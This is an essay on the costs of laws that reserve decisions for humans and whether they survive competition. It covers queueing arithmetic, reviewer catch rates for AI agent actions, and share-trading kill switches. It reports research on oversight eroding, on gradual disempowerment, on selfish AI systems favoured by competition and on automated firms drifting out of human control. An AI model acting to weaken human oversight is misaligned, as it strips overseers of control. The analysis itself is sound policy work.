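# What rules reserving decisions for humans cost, and whether they survive competition between firms and jurisdictions

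## Rules that keep decisions in human hands, and the claim that competition defeats them

A reserved-authority rule keeps a decision, or the power to stop one, in human hands even where a machine could act alone. Such laws are older than artificial intelligence, but they matter more as AI systems take on work that only people could do before, such as driving a truck, judging a loan application or running much of a company. Some lawmakers hope that a person will catch the machine's mistakes. Others want somebody to sue or punish when things go wrong, and others believe that certain judgments, such as whether to send someone to prison, belong to people however well a machine might make them.

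The usual objection is that people are slow and expensive compared with software. A firm that must employ them for a decision may therefore lose business to a firm that doesn't have to, and a country that requires them may lose the firms. On this view, the rules eventually fail unless many countries adopt them together. Whether that is right depends on how much the human step costs and how easily the business can move elsewhere, and both vary widely by industry.

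### Four forms of the rule

The most demanding form in common use is *sign-off*, where a human must approve each decision before it takes effect. A pharmacist who checks a prescription before the customer gets the medicine is giving sign-off, even if a machine counted the pills. *Stop authority* is less demanding. The automated system acts without approval, but a human can halt or override it, as an attendant can stop a fairground ride. A *presence requirement* puts a qualified human on the spot whether or not there is anything to do, such as a lifeguard beside a swimming pool or a driver in the cab of a train that could run itself. An *answerable-human requirement* means that a named person must hold a particular office in a firm and bear liability for what the firm does. British company law has a mild version, which requires every company to have at least one human director.

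Sign-off adds a cost to every decision, so its total cost grows with the number of decisions. The lifeguard costs the same whether three people are swimming or thirty, and a firm that makes a million decisions a day needs no more directors than one that makes ten.

Some proposals go further than any of the four. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) sets out a division of power among states, companies, people and AI systems. It includes mandatory human override in high-stakes domains and suggests banning AI systems from decisions such as criminal sentencing and asylum. A ban is stricter than requiring human sign-off, because a judge who merely approves a machine's sentence has left the decision to the machine.

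### How competition is supposed to wear the rules away

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) want humans to stay in charge, but their paper *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the fullest version of the economic objection. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because neither can run without people. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of US national income, and governments rely largely on taxes from citizens who work. This dependence would end if machines did the work. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their remedies, then explain why they expect such rules to hold only for a while.

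If two firms compete in the same market and only one has people check its AI systems' decisions about investments, suppliers and stock, that firm will pay more for worse results once the systems decide better and faster than people. It may eventually be unable to compete. Other costs also favor AI systems, because employing people involves minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, which have few equivalents for AI, and a firm can copy a trained system for the price of the computing.

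A law that binds every firm in the market removes this problem, because no firm is allowed the advantage. But it also sacrifices whatever value the delegation would have produced. The more value it sacrifices, the more a firm gains by evading it. Kulveit and colleagues expect strong pressure on companies to hand authority to AI systems regardless of the law, and they expect companies to use their growing wealth to change it.

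A country that forgoes some of the economic benefit of AI to keep its people in charge may likewise fall behind countries that do not, and the strongest economies could be those whose citizens have the least say. Competitive pressure is even stronger on armed forces, since a general who waits for human approval may lose to one who does not. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) sensibly concludes that each nation might do best to insist that its *adversaries* keep humans in control. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that success depends on international coordination under growing pressure, and that limits on AI influence will "serve mostly as stopgaps", though perhaps important ones on the way to a more durable solution.

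In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that come to deal mainly with one another and drift out of human control. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition among AI systems would work like natural selection and favour selfish systems.

In the language of game theory this is a social dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting and all of them do worse when everyone defects. Dasdan (2025), in the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists five conditions for one:

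- there are several independent players;
- each faces a two-way choice, and one of the options harms the others;
- the harmful option pays better whatever the others do;
- everyone would be better off if all held back;
- nobody can easily enforce restraint.

The list also shows where the argument could fail. Within one country, a law with real penalties supplies the enforcement, and if the penalties are large enough, the harmful option is no longer profitable. There are also usually more than two options. A legislature that finds sign-off too expensive can require stop authority instead and keep much of the control for much less money.

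It is hard to dispute that the incentive to get round a rule rises with the value the rule gives up, but Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how large that incentive is. A firm acts on it only when the gain exceeds the cost of moving, hiding or lobbying, and for many rules that may never happen. The argument also assumes that the human check has stopped being useful. Where a person still catches expensive mistakes, a firm that removes the person is at a disadvantage. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) states this condition for company boards. Human oversight stays essential as long as humans are at least competitive at some tasks, including monitoring, and it erodes as machines overtake them. The article regards this erosion as a matter of time. That may be right, but the timing could be quite different for different kinds of decision, such as share orders and asylum claims.

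### Repeal, relocation, re-registration and nominal compliance

To say that competition defeats a rule can mean several things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

The simplest way for competition to defeat such a rule is for a government to weaken or repeal it, either because it fears losing business or because firms have persuaded it to. When governments do this in turn, each to attract or keep business, the result is a race to the bottom. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes some moves in that direction in AI policy. China's regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the final version of their 2023 rules on generative AI, and in May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which never became law. Neither move was specifically about human approval, but both show how readily fear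 of a foreign rival influences how rules are drafted.

Relocation leaves the law unchanged but moves servers, staff or a factory abroad, where the law doesn't apply. It is one kind of jurisdictional arbitrage, which means choosing where to operate, register or route business to fall under a lighter rule. Predictions of relocation are common. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how firms might avoid the EU's AI Act, quotes one commentator's forecast that burdensome British rules would drive online platforms to move their servers abroad. Abiri cites a survey in which 43% of British technology founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters out of the country. But considering a move doesn't commit them to it, and founders who want lighter rules have a reason to say they might leave.

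A cheaper kind of arbitrage is to re-register an activity in another jurisdiction without moving it, as shipowners do when they change a ship's flag. Something similar could happen under a single law if authorities apply it differently. The EU's AI Act provides for national "sandboxes", in which developers can test AI systems under a regulator's supervision, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that developers will shop among them wherever they see a difference in approach.

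Firms can also stay where they are and comply in name only, keeping a human at the desk who no longer decides anything. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) cites Ben Green's argument that people cannot do the overseeing such policies require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing them. It adds that people may have limited room to override an AI system even where everyone praises human intervention. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy*, a firm could even try to escape the AI Act by inserting a person between an AI system and its output, then arguing that the output came from the person.

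Some of these losses are easier to see than others. Repeal appears in the statute book, relocation in trade and employment figures, and re-registration in a public register, but nominal compliance may stay hidden until there is an accident or a lawsuit. The losses also respond to different remedies. An agreement between countries removes much of the reason to move or re-register, and it weakens the case for repeal. It does very little about a reviewer who approves decisions without reading them, because the reviewer's employer would want this even if every country had the same rules. So the coordination that Kulveit and colleagues ask for would address only part of the problem they describe, even if countries achieved it.

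Coordination is also difficult. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments and companies will have to trade the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, where rules differ from place to place. Countries that share interests will probably push for agreement within clubs, despite strong pressures towards isolation.

### The case that rules cost little

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks the competitive argument rests on false premises. Abiri calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must drop its safety rules to win a race for advanced AI. Two of the premises, that speed creates a lasting lead and that regulation slows firms a lot, bear on human decision-making.

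Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by users' preferences, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times China's AI computing capacity and, in 2024, attracted $109 billion of private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion. If a lead lasts only months, it is not worth a country giving up its safeguards to get one.

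That argument works well for nations racing to build AI, but less well for firms that use it. When every firm can soon buy an equally capable system, the remaining difference between them is how freely each may use it. Fast diffusion could therefore make human sign-off requirements *more* important in determining who wins a market.

Abiri concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do, and gives examples of oversight that coincided with faster approvals. Firms in the British financial regulator's sandbox got their products authorised 40% faster than usual. After the US Congress reformed drug regulation in 1992 and later years, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Abiri concedes that bad rules do hold firms back, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It raised banks' costs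 by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks disproportionately.

Most of the favourable examples, however, are approvals that a product needs only once. A company waits ten months for its drug to be approved and then sells it for years. A sign-off rule requires a person to approve every decision, and the record of drug reviews doesn't show how a business fares under that requirement.

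### What environmental rules did to competitiveness

Abiri relies most on environmental law, where economists have had rules to study since the 1970s. The fear then, much like the fear now, was that strict countries would lose their dirty industries to lax ones, which would become "pollution havens". Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, reviewed the research and found that the rules can have measurable adverse effects on trade, employment, plant location and productivity in the short run, mainly in a small set of polluting and energy-intensive sectors. They also found that these effects are small compared with the general trends in production.

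Some of the measured costs and effects are very small. In 2005, American manufacturing plants spent an average of 0.4% of their turnover complying with environmental rules, and even paper mills, steelworks and oil refineries spent only about 1%. In a study of 42 countries, a 10% wider gap in energy prices between two trading partners raised imports by 0.2%, and such gaps explained 0.01% of the variation in trade. Transport costs, the quality of local workers and closeness to customers matter more. The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* reports a similar result for Europe's carbon market, which requires industrial sites to hold permits for their emissions. Emissions fell by 10% between 2005 and 2012, and the economic effects on firms were either insignificant or positive.

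Abiri claims a bit more than this research supports. Abiri invokes the Porter hypothesis, the economist Michael Porter's claim that well-designed rules prompt enough innovation to more than pay for themselves. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found strong evidence that environmental rules prompt cleaner technology, but no good evidence that the gains outweigh the costs for the firms that bear them. The rules do cost those firms something, though usually not much.

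It is also not entirely clear why the measured effects are so small. One explanation that Dechezleprêtre and Sato offer is that companies exaggerate the threat when they lobby. Another is that governments go easy on the industries most likely to leave, in which case competition has already weakened the rules before anyone measures their effects. Governments did something like this openly in Europe's carbon market. In an earlier policy brief with the same title, Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2014) note that governments gave out free permits generously in the market's first two phases to compensate firms for a possible loss of competitiveness. The carbon market is therefore a poor test of what happens when a rule comes without compensation.

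### Why software may be different

The averages also understate the effect on mobile firms, which matter most here. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2003) found that the industries with the highest clean-up costs are also the least mobile. A cement works, for example, would not move to save 1% of turnover. Among polluting industries that can move, clean-up costs had a significant effect on imports. Distance also matters. In New York State during the 1980s, counties under strict air-quality rules received nearly 63% fewer relocating plants than counties under lax ones, and a plant that is already moving can easily choose the next county. A trading program or a company's registration may be easier to move than any factory in these studies, and some of them can move to another country as easily as a plant can move to the next county.

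The cost may also be proportionally much larger. Clean-up spending adds a little to the price of a tonne of steel, but a human who approves a decision that software would make in a thousandth of a second can account for nearly all of its cost and latency (the delay between an event and the response to it). Where the fastest bidder takes the whole deal, a firm that is even slightly late loses it.

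There is also little reason to expect the burden of these rules to fade. In the largest American plant-level study that Dechezleprêtre and Sato review, strict air-quality rules cut the productivity of polluting plants by 4.8%, and almost all of the loss came in the first year. A factory can install its filters once, but a human reviewer has to be paid every year, while the AI alternative keeps getting cheaper. By Abiri's figures, the price of running an AI model of a given quality fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Innovation can also make pollution controls cheaper without making the air dirtier, whereas the obvious way to make human review cheaper is to have people check less, which amounts to nominal compliance.

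This does not apply to every decision. A hospital cannot move its patients to another country to escape a rule about who approves their treatment, and a few minutes of a doctor's time add little to the price of an operation. For decisions like these, the environmental record is probably a fair guide, and the fear of competition is probably exaggerated.

### Cost, mobility and what a rule attaches to

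Much of Kulveit and colleagues' disagreement with Abiri therefore depends on how much the human step costs compared with what the business earns and with what a rival saves by leaving it out. These amounts differ from case to case. For example, a two-second delay doesn't matter to a mortgage lender but is ruinous to a high-speed trader.

Sometimes a firm can move the work itself to another jurisdiction, sometimes it can move only the paperwork, and sometimes it can move neither. Governments compete for company registrations partly because a firm can move its registration without moving its staff or customers.

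A firm can escape a rule tied to its legal home by re-registering, but to escape one tied to where the work happens, it has to move the work. A market-access condition is harder to escape because it binds anyone who serves a territory's customers or uses its roads, ports or airspace, wherever the firm is based. The EU drafted its AI Act partly on this pattern. As *Red Teaming AI Policy* notes, the Act's recitals extend it to providers and users established outside the Union when they intend their AI systems' output for use inside it. A firm that wants to avoid such a rule has to give up the territory's customers, which is a large loss in a market the size of Europe. It can still lobby for repeal, though, or comply in name only by having a person approve the system's decisions without reviewing them.

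## How to calculate the cost of a human decision

A sign-off rule can cost a firm money in four ways. The firm has to pay the reviewer. Its customers or machines have to wait for the answer. It may lose business to a faster rival during the wait. And if it can't find enough reviewers, it makes fewer decisions than its software could handle. It helps to calculate these costs separately, because a firm can often reduce one by increasing another, for instance by hiring more reviewers to shorten the wait.

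A hypothetical dispatch firm runs day and night. Its AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day about which truck carries which load and by what route, and the law requires a person to approve each one. If a review takes 2 minutes and a reviewer costs $40 an hour, the firm needs 333 hours of review a day, which costs $13,333, or $1.33 a decision. If the law required approval of only the riskiest 1%, review would take 3.3 hours and cost $133 a day, provided the reviewer did other work between approvals. If the firm instead kept someone on duty around the clock just to handle approvals, it would pay $960 a day, including the time spent waiting, just as a driver in the cab of a self-driving truck is paid for the whole trip.

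*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of outputs multiplied by the review time for each cannot exceed the reviewer time available. If the dispatch firm could find only 250 hours of reviewers a day, it could either approve 7,500 decisions properly and drop the other 2,500, or give all 10,000 a minute and a half each. Patent offices offer some evidence that shorter reviews are worse. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, examiners whose promotion leaves them fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

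### Waiting for a reviewer

For a single reviewer, the standard formula from queueing theory is

W = 1/(μ − λ)

where λ is the average number of decisions that arrive per hour, μ is the number the reviewer can handle per hour, and W is the average time in hours from arrival to approval, including the review itself. The formula assumes that decisions arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. A reviewer who needs 2 minutes on average can handle 30 an hour.

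| Decisions arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to approval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour |
| 29.5 | 98% | 2 hours |

When decisions arrive at 30 an hour, the average wait grows without limit. The reviewer can't save idle minutes from a quiet spell for a busy one, so a backlog that forms near full load takes a very long time to clear.

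A large firm suffers much less from this, because many reviewers can share one queue. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), gives the formula for several reviewers. The dispatch firm receives about 417 decisions an hour, enough to keep 13.9 people busy. With 14 on duty, a decision waits 17 minutes on average before anyone looks at it. A fifteenth reviewer cuts that to 75 seconds and a sixteenth to 28 seconds. The fifteenth adds about 10 cents to the labour cost of each decision, raising it from about $1.34 to $1.44. A firm with one reviewer would have to keep that person idle a fifth of the time to get the average down to ten minutes.

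Hiring more reviewers can't remove the 2 minutes that each review takes, which rules out sign-off for share trading in microseconds. Delay does less damage to the dispatch firm. Suppose 1,000 of its daily decisions are offers to carry a load, and rivals take 25 of those loads before a reviewer has approved the offer. At $64 of lost profit each, the firm loses $1,600 a day, or 16 cents per decision when spread over all its daily decisions. This brings the full cost of sign-off to $1.60 per decision. Delay can also make the review pointless. *SARC* points out that referring an action to a person fails if the wait lasts longer than the period in which someone could still undo the action.

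The average time per task can be misleading because it leaves out how long tasks wait. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that either does its tasks by hand, at an hour each, or reviews AI drafts. Reviewing takes half an hour, but 15% of the drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that later needs a long repair. The AI route takes less time on average (0.85 hours), but the occasional long repair holds up the tasks behind it, so queues are longer unless work arrives fast enough to keep the manual team busy more than about 76% of the time.

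### Why the penalty grows as AI improves

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job helps only as much as the remaining part allows. If people do a share *h* of the work and AI does the rest *s* times faster than before, the whole job speeds up by

1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes, 5 of which are human approval, and AI makes the other 95 minutes of work 100 times faster. The whole task now takes 5.95 minutes, which is 16.8 times faster, and approval's share of the time has risen from 5% to 84%. Even an infinitely fast AI system could make the task only 20 times faster, because approval would still take 5 minutes.

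The effect on competition is larger than that suggests. Before AI, a rival that skipped approval finished in 95 minutes instead of 100, which few customers would notice. With AI 100 times faster than people, the rival finishes in 0.95 minutes instead of 5.95, more than six times as fast. If AI becomes 1,000 times faster, the rival is 54 times as fast. The same happens to prices if costs fall in line with time. At $40 an hour, AI that is 100 times faster cuts the cost of the rest of the job from $63 to 63 cents, while the approval still costs $3.33.

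*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to AI-assisted work in general, where the part that only a person can handle limits the speedup. The formula assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the formula to chip design, notes that steps in real work overlap. If a truck takes ten minutes to load, a five-minute approval completed during loading does not delay the truck.

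Measured speedups are far below the advertised ones. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares two figures from OpenAI for GDPval, its test of AI on professional tasks. OpenAI announced that AI models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. In its paper, it reported a speedup of 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5, its leading model in 2025, when an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures. A better model would fail less often, but Lijo calculates that the review time alone caps the speedup at 3.6 times.

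Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy on this contrast in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. The cost of automating a task keeps falling with the price of computing, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time, which is scarce. They expect checking to become the main limit on growth.

They may overestimate how much work checking takes, since AI can help with that too. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt claims met the legal requirements for a court to rule against a defendant who hadn't responded. An AI assistant cut the time by 24% to 34%, depending on the requirement, and raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of breast screening that compared AI-supported reading of the scans with the standard reading by two people. With AI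 support, the reading workload was 44% lower, and the number of cancers found was 6.4 per 1,000 women rather than 5.0. These savings are large but far smaller than the hundredfold speedup in the example.

### When sign-off pays for itself

Sign-off also has a benefit, and a firm comes out ahead when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > labour + delay

with everything measured per decision. Suppose the dispatch system gets 2% of its decisions wrong, reviewers catch half of the mistakes, and each mistake costs $200. Sign-off then saves $2.00 a decision and costs $1.60. The firm gains $4,000 a day from it and would keep its reviewers without any law.

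If a better system gets only 0.5% of decisions wrong, the saving drops to 50 cents per decision, and human sign-off on every decision costs $11,000 a day more than it saves. Having a person approve only the riskiest 1% may still be worthwhile. If those 100 decisions contain 10 of the day's 50 mistakes and the reviewer catches 5, the firm saves $1,000, which is just enough to pay the reviewer even if they do no other work that day.

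Lijo calculates a similar threshold from the time each step takes. If it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error that is there, 10 minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to deal with one that got through, then checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that its system is that good, a firm would need human reviewers to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

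This calculation counts only the firm's own loss. If each dispatch mistake also costs other people $800, in blocked roads or spoiled goods, sign-off at the 0.5% error rate is worth $2.50 a decision to everyone combined but only 50 cents to the firm. Catalini and colleagues describe the same problem for AI in general, with firms gaining from systems that nobody has checked while others bear much of the risk. Competition threatens a rule in this situation because the rule does some good but the firm would still like to be rid of it.

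### How many errors reviewers catch

The assumption that reviewers catch half of the mistakes may be too optimistic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask its users to approve each command. Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of mistakes, sign-off would save the dispatch firm just 54 cents a decision, even with the worse system.

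Anthropic was justifying a decision to stop asking for these approvals, and its testers had no real projects to lose. But its data also cover ordinary users, who approve 97% of requests for single commands but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so people seem to pay attention when the decisions are fewer and larger. Business teams that switched to the automated check completed about 25% more code changes. That is a rough measure of how much the interruptions slowed work, although the teams that switched may have differed in other ways.

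*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a shorter test in which people did better. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones and spent 142 seconds in total, about 8 per decision. In another group, a model approved the harmless-looking actions and left people to review only 10, including all 7 that overreached. This group blocked 53.9% and spent 120 seconds. Cutting the requests by almost half saved 22 seconds and didn't make people noticeably more careful.

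Errors that look like good work are harder to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the automatic checks. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 on those where they didn't, so a rule that sets no minimum time may lead to quick reviews that miss faults. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers 57%, though each group had only six or seven people.

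A wrong suggestion can make a reviewer less accurate than no suggestion would. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that trainee radiologists chose the right next step for 84.0% of breast scans when the AI estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong, though the more senior trainees stayed accurate. Wrong suggestions also complicate plans to send people only the riskiest cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who received only the questions on which an AI model had low confidence still adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

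Selecting the risky cases is difficult, and some systems do it much better than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

### Load, rarity and disuse

Overworked reviewers check less, and this can be a reasonable choice. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so a sensible reviewer under pressure lets more drafts through unread. In one of their examples, as risky drafts become more common and the queue lengthens, the reviewer goes from checking every draft with at least an 11% chance of error to checking only those above 33%.

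Rare errors are also harder to find. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested how well people spot false matches made by face recognition software. At the strictest setting the software made fewer mistakes, but the reviewers' detection rate was less than half what it was at looser settings, presumably because the remaining pairs of faces look very alike. A better system can therefore reduce the value of review both by making fewer errors and by leaving errors that reviewers are less likely to catch. If the dispatch firm's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% and the share caught falls from a half to a quarter, the saving per decision falls from $2.00 to $0.25.

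Keeping people alert may also cost more. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the pay needed for consistent vigilance rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. When the AI is rarely wrong, someone who approves everything unread is nearly always right, so an employer who pays for accuracy can hardly tell that person from a careful colleague.

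It is less clear whether reviewers also lose their skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI wears away the judgement that oversight needs, and that repeated requests make people stop reading what they approve. The best-known evidence comes from bowel examinations in Poland. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats this result as only a signal because it comes from one before-and-after study. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no similar decline in a later Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. The doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before using AI and in 30.0%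 after giving it up.

The Norwegian doctors had all learned the job without AI. Catalini and colleagues worry more about people who will never learn it that way, since AI takes over the junior work that trains experts. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends one remedy, regular practice without the system, just as pilots have to fly without the autopilot. If the dispatch firm's reviewers spent a tenth of their hours on such practice, labour would cost another 16 cents a decision.

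### When a firm moves

A firm that loses money on sign-off still has to decide whether leaving is worth it. Moving makes sense when

yearly saving > cost of moving ÷ years over which the firm spreads it + yearly profit lost in markets that the old territory controls

The saving must be net of the errors that reviewers would have caught. For the dispatch firm with the better system and reviewers who catch half of its mistakes, the net saving is $11,000 a day, or about $4.0 million a year. If a move costs $6 million in new offices, severance pay and legal fees, and the firm spreads this over five years, the annual cost is $1.2 million.

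If the rule applies only to dispatch desks inside the territory, the firm can direct the same trucks from abroad. It might lose $0.5 million a year in public contracts that the government reserves for local firms. The move then costs $1.7 million a year and saves $4.0 million, so the firm moves.

Now suppose the territory adds a market-access condition that bars anyone from dispatching trucks on its roads without sign-off, wherever the desk is. The firm earns $9 million a year there before the cost of sign-off. Leaving would save it $4.0 million a year but cost $10.2 million, including those lost earnings, so it stays. A small territory has less power to keep the firm, which would leave if it earned less than $2.8 million a year there.

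Whether moving saves the firm money depends on how good the AI is. With the system that got 2% of decisions wrong, sign-off saved more than it cost, so the firm had no reason to move. As the errors disappear, the saving from moving grows, but it cannot exceed the full cost of the human step, $5.8 million a year at this volume. A firm that values the territory at $9 million would therefore stay even if the system became perfect, unless the number of decisions or the cost of delay grew substantially. The government could also require approval of only the riskiest 1% of decisions. On the figures above, those reviews pay for themselves, so the firm would gain nothing by leaving.

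## Share trading: limits and stop buttons in place of approval for each order

The dispatch firm could wait two minutes for a reviewer and lose only a few loads. A high-speed share trader can't wait even the quarter of a second or so that a person takes to press a button after seeing a signal, because by then other firms' computers have taken the deal. European and American regulators therefore ask people to approve the trading program, set its limits, and then watch it with the power to stop it, rather than approve each order.

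### Races for out-of-date prices

Much of the need for speed comes from prices that are briefly wrong. A market maker is a firm that posts prices at which it will buy and sell a share, and earns the difference. Suppose it is offering shares at £10.00 when the price of share-index futures jumps in Chicago, and the shares are suddenly worth £10.01. Rivals send orders to buy at £10.00 while the market maker tries to cancel its offer. The exchange handles these messages one at a time, so the first to arrive wins even if it is only a millionth of a second ahead. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

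Ordinary market data don't show who lost such a race, because an order that arrives too late never changes the exchange's list of offers. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses records that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, obtained with its legal powers. They include every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, even the replies sent to firms that were too late. The records cover the 350 largest British companies on 43 trading days between August and October 2015, and contain about 2.2 billion messages.

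The three economists counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The attempts also had to be so close together that the second participant could not have been reacting to the first. The economists set this time limit by adding the exchange's processing time, typically 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), to the fastest reaction they saw from any trading firm, 29 microseconds. They never let the limit exceed 500 microseconds.

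Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, about one a minute. The average race lasted 79 microseconds from the first success to the first failure, and the most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. The quarter of a second a person takes to react is about 3,000 times as long as the average race. The races in one of these shares took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of the trading volume.

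Winning a race was worth only about £2 on average, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate the races were worth £60 million a year in Britain and around $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is rough because it assumes other exchanges resemble London's. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how far apart two messages can be and still count as a race.

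A market maker whose staff had to approve every cancellation would lose all of these races. It could protect itself only by posting worse prices, and it would then lose customers. Slower firms do survive in the London data, where those outside the fastest six supplied 58% of the shares that changed hands in races, but their computers were still far quicker than any person.

Human judgement costs much less for an investor who isn't racing to trade first. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost of latency arbitrage to everyone else at 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or £53 on a £1 million purchase. A pension fund pays roughly that whether its manager takes a second or an afternoon to decide. Requiring human sign-off therefore rules out some ways of trading shares but hardly affects others.

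### What people approve instead

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has applied since 2018. Its Article 17 requires firms that trade by algorithm to keep effective controls over their systems, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) gives the details. The table shows how these rules apply to one order.

| Stage | What the software does | What a person can do |
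|---|---|---|
| Before the program starts | Runs in a separate test environment | Authorise the program, or refuse; set limits on prices, order values and positions |
| Creating the order | Chooses the share, price and quantity | Nothing |
| Checking the order | Blocks it if it breaks a limit | Let a blocked order through in exceptional cases |
| At the exchange | Matches it with another order, if there is one | Nothing in time |
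| Waiting for a match | Keeps the order open | Cancel it, along with any or all of the firm's other orders |
| After the trade | Raises an alert within five seconds if something looks wrong | Investigate, shut down the program or withdraw from the market |

A person must therefore still give approval at two points. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise each new program and each substantial update. Before a firm can send an order that its own limits have blocked, its risk managers must check the order and a designated person must authorise it. This resembles the dispatch firm's arrangement, in which reviewers approved only the riskiest 1% of decisions. The firm must also have a counter that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated trades, and only a designated member of staff can switch the system back on.

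People have the authority to stop the program while it is running. Both the trader in charge of it and a risk controller who doesn't answer to that trader must monitor it in real time. The firm must also have what the regulation calls "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all its unfilled orders at once. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order, though it need not be a single button, since a firm may have several systems.

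Firms can still have people approve each order. If a program only recommends investments and people place the orders, the regulation exempts the program from the testing requirements.

The American equivalent is Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which dates from 2010. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls that reject orders above pre-set credit or capital limits and orders that look like mistakes or duplicates. Surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately. The rule doesn't expressly require a kill function, but it makes the chief executive answerable by requiring them to certify every year that the controls comply.

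Limits and stop buttons are cheap because the cost of human supervision hardly depends on the number of orders. Suppose a firm sends a million orders during an 8.5-hour day and pays two people $100 an hour each to watch them. That costs $1,700, or less than a fifth of a cent per order. Reviewing every order for two minutes at the same pay would cost $3.3 million a day, not counting any business lost to faster rivals during the reviews. The automatic checks add some delay, but software can do them in microseconds or less, and every firm subject to the rule has to make them.

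A firm can still comply in name only by setting its limits too high to block anything. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, says in its guidance *Market Access Rule* that its examiners have found firms with limits that were unreasonable for their business. Some firms also lacked adequate procedures for approving changes to limits during the day. A loose limit causes no trouble on an ordinary day, so a firm may not discover the problem until a trading program malfunctions.

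### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

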